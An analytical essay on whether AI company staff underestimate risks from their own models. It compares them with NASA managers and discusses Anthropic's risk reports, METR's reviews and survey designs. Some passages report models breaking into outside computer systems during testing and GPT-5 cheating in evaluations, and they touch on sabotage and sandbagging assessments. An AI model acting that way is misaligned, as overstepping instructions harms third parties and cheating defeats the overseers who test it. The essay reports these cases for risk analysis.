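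The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle, or about one in 68. The working engineers' estimate for the whole vehicle was close to that rate, while the managers' was too low by a factor of about 1,500. The record is much weaker evidence about the engines, which caused neither loss. If every flight had a 2% chance of an engine disaster, the chance of flying 135 times without one would have been only 7%. The independent engineer may therefore have been too pessimistic, unless later improvements made the engines safer. There were too few flights to tell whether 1 in 300 or 1 in 10,000 was closer to the true engine risk.

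Feynman spoke to the engineers after the accident, when a high estimate of the risk was easier to believe and to admit. But the record of earlier rockets also supported a high estimate. A safety officer had studied almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed. From those records, Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate for each rocket slightly below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that these rockets were a poor comparison because they hadn't carried people.

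Self-selection alone can't explain the gap between the risk estimates of NASA's engineers and managers, because both groups had chosen to work there. NASA may have promoted optimists, or managers may have become optimistic because they had a launch schedule to keep. Feynman didn't follow anyone from one job to the other, so his account can't settle which happened. The managers may also not have believed their own figure, and Feynman wasn't sure whether NASA's exaggeration was for "internal or external consumption". Similarly, when an AI company publishes a risk rating, its staff may privately think the risk is higher.

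Feynman showed how NASA managers talked themselves into confidence. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals weren't meant to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had failed. He compared it to a crack a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge, which would mean the bridge had no safety factor.

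Officials also treated each successful flight as evidence that the next would be safe. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If the risk of failure on each flight was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all succeed, and if it was 1 in 100,000, success was almost certain. Those 24 successes therefore barely help to distinguish between the two risks.

### How much carries over to AI companies?

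By the same arithmetic, a company that has released 24 AI models without a catastrophe has learned very little about whether the risk of each release is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Its record is even weaker evidence than the shuttle's if each model is more capable than the last, because the shuttle stayed much the same from one flight to the next.

Google's results apply best to judgments that can soon be checked, such as whether a model will be ready on time or how well it will do on a benchmark. Staff at AI companies are probably too optimistic about those at first and improve with practice. But Google's forecasters improved because they found out every quarter who had been wrong. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about human extinction, so we have little reason to expect practice to remove a bias about it. The size of Google's bias doesn't carry over either. A deadline forecast can be off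 by 10 percentage points, but it makes no sense to add 10 points when staff estimate the risk from their own model at 1 in 10,000.

AI staff differ most from the other groups in what they say publicly. Hubinger gave a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear plant employee saying the same about the nuclear industry. The toxicologists and plant employees are therefore poor evidence of how staff at safety-focused companies estimate AI's overall risk, since talking about danger is normal there and may even help a career. They are better evidence of how staff judge their own company's models, which is more like a chemical company's toxicologist judging its chemicals.

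Seniority may also work differently at AI companies. At NASA and the British chemical company, managers saw less danger than the technical experts did. Samuel Marks said that among AI developers, more senior people are more concerned. If he is right, AI companies have avoided one of NASA's worst problems, at least in judging the risks of AI in general. But he didn't say whether senior staff are also more worried about the models their own company is about to release, the kind of judgment NASA's managers got wrong.

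## Do staff underestimate the risks of their own company's models?

In September 2026, Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but described the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He was worried about future systems that might improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) also reported both views. The Next Web noted that the 10% was a personal estimate and not a company forecast, but "low" was also Anthropic's official rating at the time.

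### Why both estimates can be right

These two views, like the estimates of Ana, the invented engineer, are consistent if most of the danger comes from later models. Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this year, and the chance doubles every year as models become more capable. In the tenth year the chance is about 5%, and the total for the decade is just under 10%. Half of that total comes from the last year and only a thousandth from the first.

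Cognitive dissonance could produce the same pair of answers, since fear of future AI supports the company's mission, while fear of the models it already sells would make staff feel that they were doing harm now. Hubinger was also one of two internal reviewers of an earlier assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. He therefore knows the evidence unusually well and shares some responsibility for the conclusion.

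In the doubling example, the yearly risk grows about tenfold every three or four years, so honest ratings of new models should keep rising. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. This is weak evidence against the idea that staff can't bring themselves to report bad news. But the ratings are words rather than numbers, so nobody can tell whether they are rising as fast as the risk.

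### What staff said about particular models

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff come closer to testing this, because each covers a single model. In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of 16 participants at first thought the model might soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic followed up only with those five and reported that none of them still held that view. Because it did not follow up with the other 11, the count could fall but not rise.

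One-sided checking biases a result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of 16 people believe a model has crossed a threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. One believer then answers "no" and three doubters answer "yes", for a total of six "yes" answers. If the company goes back to only those six and corrects the misreadings, three "yes" answers remain. The believer who wrongly answered "no" is not asked again, so the survey counts three believers instead of four.

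One of the five never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had at most 15 answers. Even if all 15 were a sincere "no", up to 18% of similar staff could hold the opposite view without the result being surprising. METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and more neutral framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

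Two months later, four of 18 staff gave Claude Mythos Preview an even chance of soon replacing an entry-level researcher. Five of 16 had initially said something similar about Opus 4.6, but none still did after follow-up questions. If Anthropic didn't ask the 18 follow-up questions, the two groups' first answers were much the same, and the apparent rise in concern came mostly from following up with only the Opus 4.6 group.

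Staff have also estimated how much faster AI makes their own work, and outsiders suspect them of exaggerating. A forum thread, *wunan's shortform*, discusses a system card in which heavy users at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. Commenters didn't believe it, and one cited a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff were saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They answered by adding emoji reactions to a poll in the company's chat system, where colleagues can normally see who chose what. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

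*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) showed how a twelvefold gain could be consistent with METR's finding that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra allowed for four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times by now, since the easiest discoveries come early. Both her number and the staff poll's are rough, so the match may be a coincidence, but it means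 the poll's figure of 12 isn't obviously exaggerated.

Another check is to look at what staff produce. Kwa, also of METR, tried to infer researchers' real speed-up from Anthropic's figures for how much code it writes, though some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. A reader explained that if a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up, even instant coding would at most double their output. A larger rise would mean that the other work had become faster too, or that people were writing code that previously wouldn't have been worth writing.

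If staff do overrate how useful their models are, that bias also makes the models look more dangerous, because a model that speeds up research twelvefold is closer to running the research by itself. Pride in the models can therefore raise staff estimates of risk, as worry can.

### A speed-up of just under two

The best-documented disagreement between Anthropic and outsiders is about this speed-up. According to Cotra, the company meets its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

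In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

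The wording matters because the estimate was so close to two. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" correctly describes the central estimate, but few readers would guess from it that the odds were nearly even.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of 15 July. But it disagreed about how close the models were to Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

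The same day, METR published a much larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks working on it at the company, where they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

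The main benchmark measure put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make its later progress look more dramatic. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate, so two honest people with the same data could disagree about whether the company had crossed its threshold.

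Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

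Anthropic's position changed that month. Just before METR published, the company told investors in its S-1 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

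That distinction doesn't fully settle what happened in August, because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. If staff expected in August that the pace would soon double, the company had already met its threshold, whatever its indicators showed.

### When outsiders were less worried

Some outsiders had expected less acceleration than Anthropic reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In late September, Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 was closer to Anthropic's estimate than to Greenblatt's, though the three may not have measured exactly the same thing.

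Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. He found it odd that so many people were surprised, since insiders had been saying for months that what they saw at work alarmed them.

METR's earlier assessments of individual models depended heavily on how much access it had. On 23 September, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. When it published that judgment in November, it referred readers to its newer assessment for a fuller picture, since the newer one drew on much more internal information.

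This episode is evidence against the idea that staff generally see less danger in their models than outsiders do. Here, staff seem to have seen more. But it is only one case, and it concerns what the models can do. An engineer may find it easier to admit that a model is very capable than that it might behave badly.

### How independent are the outside checks?

Agreement between a company and an outside evaluator is weaker evidence that they are right if the evaluator relies on the company's data. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access. If those benchmark scores had been misleading, Anthropic and METR would probably have made the same mistake.

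Anthropic also has some control over what METR publishes. It could review and edit the summaries for both Mythos models, although METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the study of research speed, METR had sole control of the methods and conclusions and took no payment, but Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information.

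Even these limited reviews have had some effect. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6 in early 2026, one on sabotage and one on automated research, and the company prepared a revised version of each. But Outlook India reported that Anthropic hadn't given Mythos 5.1 to security organisations outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

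The nearest equivalents at other companies are harder to use for judging whether staff underestimate risks. According to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025), METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and found many cases of the model cheating, but thought it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, but METR didn't test whether the staff who gave those answers were biased.

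The closest thing to an outside check of Google DeepMind's own risk ratings is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report aimed to assess that danger directly rather than to check ratings the companies had already published.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Anthropic had not directly called such break-ins unlikely in its earlier assessments, because it was rating the chance of a catastrophe, and these weren't one. It argued in its February report that its models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own, but it allowed for "limited context-dependent misalignment". A model that oversteps its instructions during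 a hacking test could fit that description.

Still, Anthropic later cited incidents of this kind to explain its higher misalignment rating, so its staff had evidently expected better behaviour when they wrote the February report.

It is hard to blame this on motive, because Anthropic had not yet found one of the incidents when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. That incident dated from January, the month before Anthropic published the rating, and was still undiscovered in March, when METR reviewed the company's sabotage report on the model.

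The security blogger notes that the August report also revealed a gap in the classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) meant to stop people from getting help with known chemical and biological weapons. The gap had lasted 11 months without Anthropic noticing. Once it did, it raised its rating of the risk from those weapons for the earlier period too.

In both cases staff were too confident because they didn't know something. People may also search less thoroughly for things they would rather not find, as in the economic model of workers who avoid thinking about danger. But a tired or overstretched team, or a careful one with a poor search tool, would miss the same things. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least this bad and was more surprised that the company chose to disclose them all. A company determined to look safe would have withheld some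 of them.

### Telling the explanations apart

A company's published assessment can be more reassuring than an outsider's for several reasons. Staff may have better information, or the facts may have changed between the two assessments. The company may have commercial reasons to play down a risk, or the writers of official documents may avoid saying anything they can't yet prove. Staff may also sincerely believe what suits them. These explanations predict different things about what the company thinks in private and what outsiders conclude after seeing the private evidence.

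| Explanation | Company's private view, compared with its public one | Outsiders who see the private evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better information inside | The same | Move towards the company's view |
| Fast-moving facts | The same | Agree with the company about the date when it wrote |
| Commercial pressure on what it publishes | More worried | Agree with the private view |
| Caution in official documents | Different, in either direction | Agree with the private view |
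| Motivated belief | The same | More worried than the company, even in private |

The August report is the only case here that can distinguish between most of these explanations, because METR saw both the private and public versions. The company expressed more concern in the private version, though both had the same date and relied on the same evidence, so neither better information nor changing facts can explain the difference. Motivated belief can't either, since staff who had convinced themselves that the threshold was far away wouldn't have written that they had plausibly passed it. After reading the private material, METR also found it plausible that they had. The problem was mostly what the company told the public.

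The case can't show whether commercial pressure or ordinary caution was responsible. A careful scientist might describe an estimate of 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2", but so would a company that preferred not to announce, shortly before selling shares, that it had reached one of its own warning thresholds.

The evidence leaves a little room for motivated belief. In private, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which was the more comfortable direction. METR's figure of 1.9 neither confirms nor refutes that, because it includes models from later months. The private version is also imperfect evidence of what its writers believed, because if they knew that METR would read it, they had a reason to be frank about doubts that an expert could spot.

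Coxon described a similar difference between public and private statements about AI in general. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to "sound sensible" but express fear privately. He had just resigned in protest, so he wasn't neutral. But if he is right, outsiders who read only official documents will underestimate how worried staff are, and may mistake discretion for self-deception.

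The other cases are less informative. The two S-1 filings don't let us separate the explanations, because new data became public, METR published its findings and Anthropic came closer to a share sale, all within about a week. Companies that sell shares can also face lawsuits over risks they failed to mention, so a cautious company has reason to admit in a filing that a threshold has been met, though in a risk report it may wait for proof. The Opus 4.6 survey's design would lower the number of worried answers whatever the staff's motives. The undiscovered incidents surprised METR as well as Anthropic. Greenblatt's low forecast is good evidence against the simplest form of the theory, that staff always see less danger than outsiders do, but it doesn't show that staff are unbiased about how their models behave.

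METR has twice agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk from automated research, once at "very low" and once at "low". This is moderately reassuring about Anthropic's estimates of the risks of its own models. But METR didn't assess whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race than without it, and cognitive dissonance is more likely to distort staff's judgment on that question.

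Repeating the August comparison at other companies would also help. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind let an evaluator compare the private and public versions of a risk report, and the public version was also more optimistic, mission commitment would be an unlikely cause of the difference at Anthropic.

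## How can selection and belief change be measured and allowed for in risk estimates?

Researchers could separate selection from belief change by questioning candidates before they decide whether to join, and questioning the same people again later. Until someone does this, analysts have to decide how far to trust staff's current risk estimates.

### Following candidates for a year

Suppose an outside organisation surveys everyone who receives a job offer from a safety-focused company, asking how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe within ten years. People answer once before they decide whether to accept and again a year later, whether or not they joined. The table shows invented averages.

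| | Before deciding | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 9% | 6% | −3 points |
| Declined | 15% | 14% | −1 point |
| Gap | 6 points | 8 points | +2 points |

A survey taken only at the end of the year would show a gap of eight points but not its cause. Six of those points existed before anyone started work, so they come from selection. Both groups then became less worried, perhaps because of public news, but the joiners' average fell by two points more, which is the estimated belief change from working at the company.

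This assumes that the joiners' average would also have fallen by one point if they had gone elsewhere. That could be wrong if many decliners took jobs at a rival whose staff think badly of the company, so researchers should record where the decliners went. They must also keep surveying joiners who quit, or they could mistake attrition for belief change.

If people's changes over the year have a standard deviation of five points, about 100 joiners and 100 decliners would be enough to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect.

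Researchers have followed people into work to study "public service motivation", which surveys usually find is higher among government employees. *Public Service Motivation and Sectoral Employment in Russia* reports that highly motivated students were more likely to take public sector jobs. Their motivation rose once they started work, but it rose about as fast in private companies, so a ministry that surveyed only its own recruits might have wrongly attributed the rise to working there. In *Public Service Motivation and Public Sector Employment in Korea*, motivation fell in every sector after people started work, while the gap between sectors remained. Both results point to selection. But *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, which followed Danish physiotherapy students into their first jobs, found that motivation was unrelated to which sector they preferred or ended up in.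 Selection may be weak within a single profession, as it was among the applicants to British utilities.

### When random answers look like changed minds

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, and this can be mistaken for belief change. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains how this problem undermined decades of research on cognitive dissonance. In the usual experiment, people rate things such as music albums, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen album's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. But someone who gives two albums a 7 may still like one slightly more, and will tend both to choose it and to rate it higher next time. Izuma and Murayama simulated people whose tastes never changed and still got the pattern that dissonance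 theory predicts.

A study of job candidates could make the same mistake if it compared only joiners and decliners who had given the same first answer. Suppose two candidates both say 10%, although on average one would say 8% and the other 12%. The first is more likely to join. A year later they say 8% and 12%, and the job appears to have moved them four points apart. Comparing whole-group averages avoids this problem, provided the random part of people's answers is unrelated to their decision. Asking everyone twice before they decide would show how large the random part is.

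Choices still seem to change preferences after researchers correct for this. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies and found 0.40. These results support dissonance theory, unlike the failed replication with student essays, but liking an album is very different from estimating a risk.

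### Have joiners learned something?

The joiners' extra two-point fall may be reasonable, because they have seen test results and safeguards that decliners haven't. Questions with checkable answers can help show whether they are learning. For example, researchers could ask both groups whether outside testers will get past a new model's safeguards within a month of its release. Joiners have probably learned something if their forecasts become both more favourable and more accurate than decliners', and are probably biased if their forecasts become more favourable but less accurate.

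It takes many questions to tell whether joiners or decliners estimate risk more accurately. Suppose joiners give each of 20 unrelated failures a 10% chance, decliners give each a 20% chance, and four of the failures happen. That matches the decliners' estimate, but if the true chance were 10%, four or more failures would still happen 13% of the time. With 100 unrelated questions, the probability of 20 or more failures would be only about 1 in 500 if the true chance were 10%.

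Arguing a case can shift people's beliefs, even about checkable facts. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, so selection can't explain later differences between the two groups. Before the debaters knew their sides, the groups held identical beliefs about relevant facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by seven percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that helped its case. After an hour of hearing both sides, they still differed by about five points. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference to these beliefs. More experienced debaters shifted less on the facts, but were as prone as the others to overrate the strength of their side's case.

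An AI company could run a similar experiment by choosing at random which employees write the case that a new model is safe and which write the case that it is dangerous. If the two groups' estimates of the risk from the company's own models were the same beforehand and differed afterwards, writing the case must have changed them. The experiment wouldn't measure the effects of owning shares or having friends at the company.

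### Hiding the developer's name

Another approach is to have staff and outsiders rate the same model, with and without knowing who built it. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to rate the same offenders from case files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If AI company staff rated a model as safer only when they knew it was their own, superior expertise would be a poor explanation for the difference.

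Raters may be able to identify a model's developer even when the name is hidden. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the developer of 98% of texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models from the text alone. Anyone with access to such a model could identify a transcript's developer, and staff who use their company's model every day may recognise its writing themselves. Showing raters only test scores would be safer, but staff might recognise those too.

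Researchers could avoid the problem by writing realistic test results for an invented model and randomly telling some staff that it was their employer's and others that it was a rival's. Medical researchers did something similar when they wrote summaries of drug trials and varied the funding source, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012). Staff couldn't recognise an invented model, but they would also have no inside knowledge of it, so the experiment couldn't show whether such knowledge makes them better judges of their employer's real models.

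### Having staff rate every company

Staff at each company could also estimate the chance that each company, including their own, will have a serious safety incident next year. The next table gives invented averages of these estimates.

| Raters | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Staff of B | 7% | 5% | 9% |
| Staff of C | 7% | 8% | 6% |

Staff at each of the three companies think their own is the safest, so at least two groups are wrong. But if we ignore each group's rating of its own company, the remaining ratings all fit a ranking of A as safest, B second and C third. Staff ratings are therefore useful for ranking companies even if every group is biased.

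Each group also rates its own company's risk three points lower than its rivals do. Loyalty might explain the gap, or staff might know about safeguards that rivals can't see. Rivals also have a motive to be harsh. With only three companies and such rare incidents, it would take many years to find out whose estimates were right, so researchers should also ask about more common events. If everyone in the industry underestimates the danger, all nine numbers in the table will be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

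### Surveying leavers and keeping answers anonymous

Former staff have seen the company from inside and no longer depend on it for a salary, but those who resigned in protest may want to justify their decision. The best approach is to compare what people say after leaving with what they said as employees. If people who left for ordinary reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, double their risk estimates after leaving, they were probably holding back before.

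Anonymous surveys let current staff speak more freely, but their written comments can reveal who they are. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The AI models they tested did best with people whose writing the models had already learned well, so a famous researcher is much easier to identify than a new engineer who has published nothing. Rewriting the text with AI only partly hides who wrote it.

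A safer survey would collect only numbers and multiple-choice answers and publish averages only for large groups. Following people over time requires linking each person's answers from one survey to the next, so an outside organisation should hold the key used to link them.

### Reporting and weighting estimates

Nobody has published results from studies like these at a frontier AI company, so analysts have to work with the estimates they have. A simple precaution is to report staff and outsiders separately. Suppose staff put the risk at 2% on average and outsiders put it at 10%. A panel with 20 staff and 80 outsiders would average 8.4%, while one with 60 staff and 40 outsiders would average 5.2%. The combined average depends on whom the organisers invited, and readers can't allow for that unless they see both groups' estimates.

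Labels can also mislead readers. In the experiment with drug trials, doctors were less willing to believe industry-funded trials, even large and well-designed ones. But a later randomised trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence of a large effect. Publishing each group's reasons along with its estimates would give readers more information than the label does.

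Analysts can also give more weight to people who have been accurate before. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's "classical model", in which experts answer the main question along with calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts score well if their ranges contain the truth about that often and are narrow enough to be informative. The analyst then averages the answers to the main question, giving high scorers more weight and poor scorers little or none.

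Weighting experts by their scores can change the combined estimate a lot. Suppose three experts put a risk at 1%, 5% and 20%. Their simple average is 8.7%, but with weights of 70%, 30% and zero, the average is 2.2%.

Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* reviews 33 uses of the classical model of structured expert judgment between 2006 and 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to check experts' accuracy. In Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighting experts by their performance did better than weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 cases. But that comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which makes the method look better than it is. Colson and Cooke note that a true test on new questions is rarely possible.

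### Do good forecasters judge catastrophe better?

The research group Epoch AI checked the AI forecasts that 421 people had made for 2025. The typical forecaster predicted the results of some tests of AI ability very accurately, expecting a score of 40% on a hard mathematics benchmark where the best model reached 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters were also overconfident about revenue, as only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the true figure.

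Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a year of good predictions didn't show which group was right about the longer term.

One forecasting question about risk shows how hard it is to find a fair check. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse of its models from "medium" to "high", and it did. One such result proves little. More importantly, OpenAI decided the answer by rating its own models, so the question would be useless for testing whether its staff rate them too leniently.

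Weighting people's estimates by their past accuracy also assumes that accuracy predicts how well they judge catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested part of this assumption using a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Those who were more accurate on the 38 questions with known answers were about as worried about long-term risks as those who were less accurate. The more accurate forecasters might still be better judges of catastrophic risk, but giving their estimates more weight would barely have changed the group's overall estimate.

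### Testing an assumed bias

When nobody knows how biased staff are, an analyst can assume several degrees of bias and see whether the conclusion changes. This works best with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling a probability of 60% gives an impossible 120%, but doubling the odds always gives a probability below 100%.

If staff put a risk at 2%, the odds are 2 to 98. Doubling the odds gives 4 to 98, a probability of 4 in 102, or about 3.9%. Multiplying the original odds by five gives 10 to 98, or about 9.3%. The table applies the same method to a general risk estimate of 10%, and includes factors below one because staff may exaggerate some risks.

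| Odds multiplied by | An estimate of 2% becomes | An estimate of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 1/2 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 35.7% |

If a regulator would delay any model with a risk above 5%, the staff estimate of 2% would allow its release. The decision would change only if the true odds were at least 2.6 times as high as staff think. The regulator can then ask whether a bias that large is plausible, which is easier than estimating its exact size.

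The result also depends on where the analyst applies the correction. In the earlier example, staff supplied three probabilities of 10%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.1%. Doubling the odds of the final answer gives 0.2%, but doubling the odds of each input before multiplying gives almost 0.6%.

### The case against discounting

Insiders may disagree with outsiders because they know more, as Anthropic's staff probably did when they reported a larger speed-up in AI research than some outsiders had forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the subject gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by 2025, so both estimates were far too low, but moving the experts' estimate towards the superforecasters' would have made it worse. This doesn't show that staff judge their own models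 well, because the experts weren't necessarily company staff and the forecast was about mathematical ability rather than danger.

Correcting for a bias of unknown size can also add error. Suppose the odds staff give are too low by a factor of 1.5. Doubling them makes the estimate too high by a factor of 1.33, a slight improvement. Multiplying them by five makes it too high by a factor of 3.3, which is much worse than no correction. A correction reduces the proportional error only if its factor is smaller than the square of the true bias, or 2.25 here. If staff aren't biased, any correction makes the estimate worse. Analysts should therefore publish the original estimate next to the adjusted ones.

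Outsiders are self-selected too, so they aren't a neutral standard. People who think AI is very dangerous often go into AI safety, while those who don't may remain economists or general forecasters. Epoch AI's forecasters came mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Comparing motives doesn't show whose estimates are more reliable, since an outside safety researcher's career may depend on the risk being high, just as an AI company's profits depend on the risk seeming low.

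An analyst who tests for bias in staff should therefore do the same for outsiders. Suppose staff estimate the risk at 6% and outside experts estimate it at 14%. Doubling the staff's odds gives 11.3%, and halving the outsiders' odds gives 7.5%. The staff estimate is now the higher of the two, so fairly modest biases on both sides could account for the whole disagreement.
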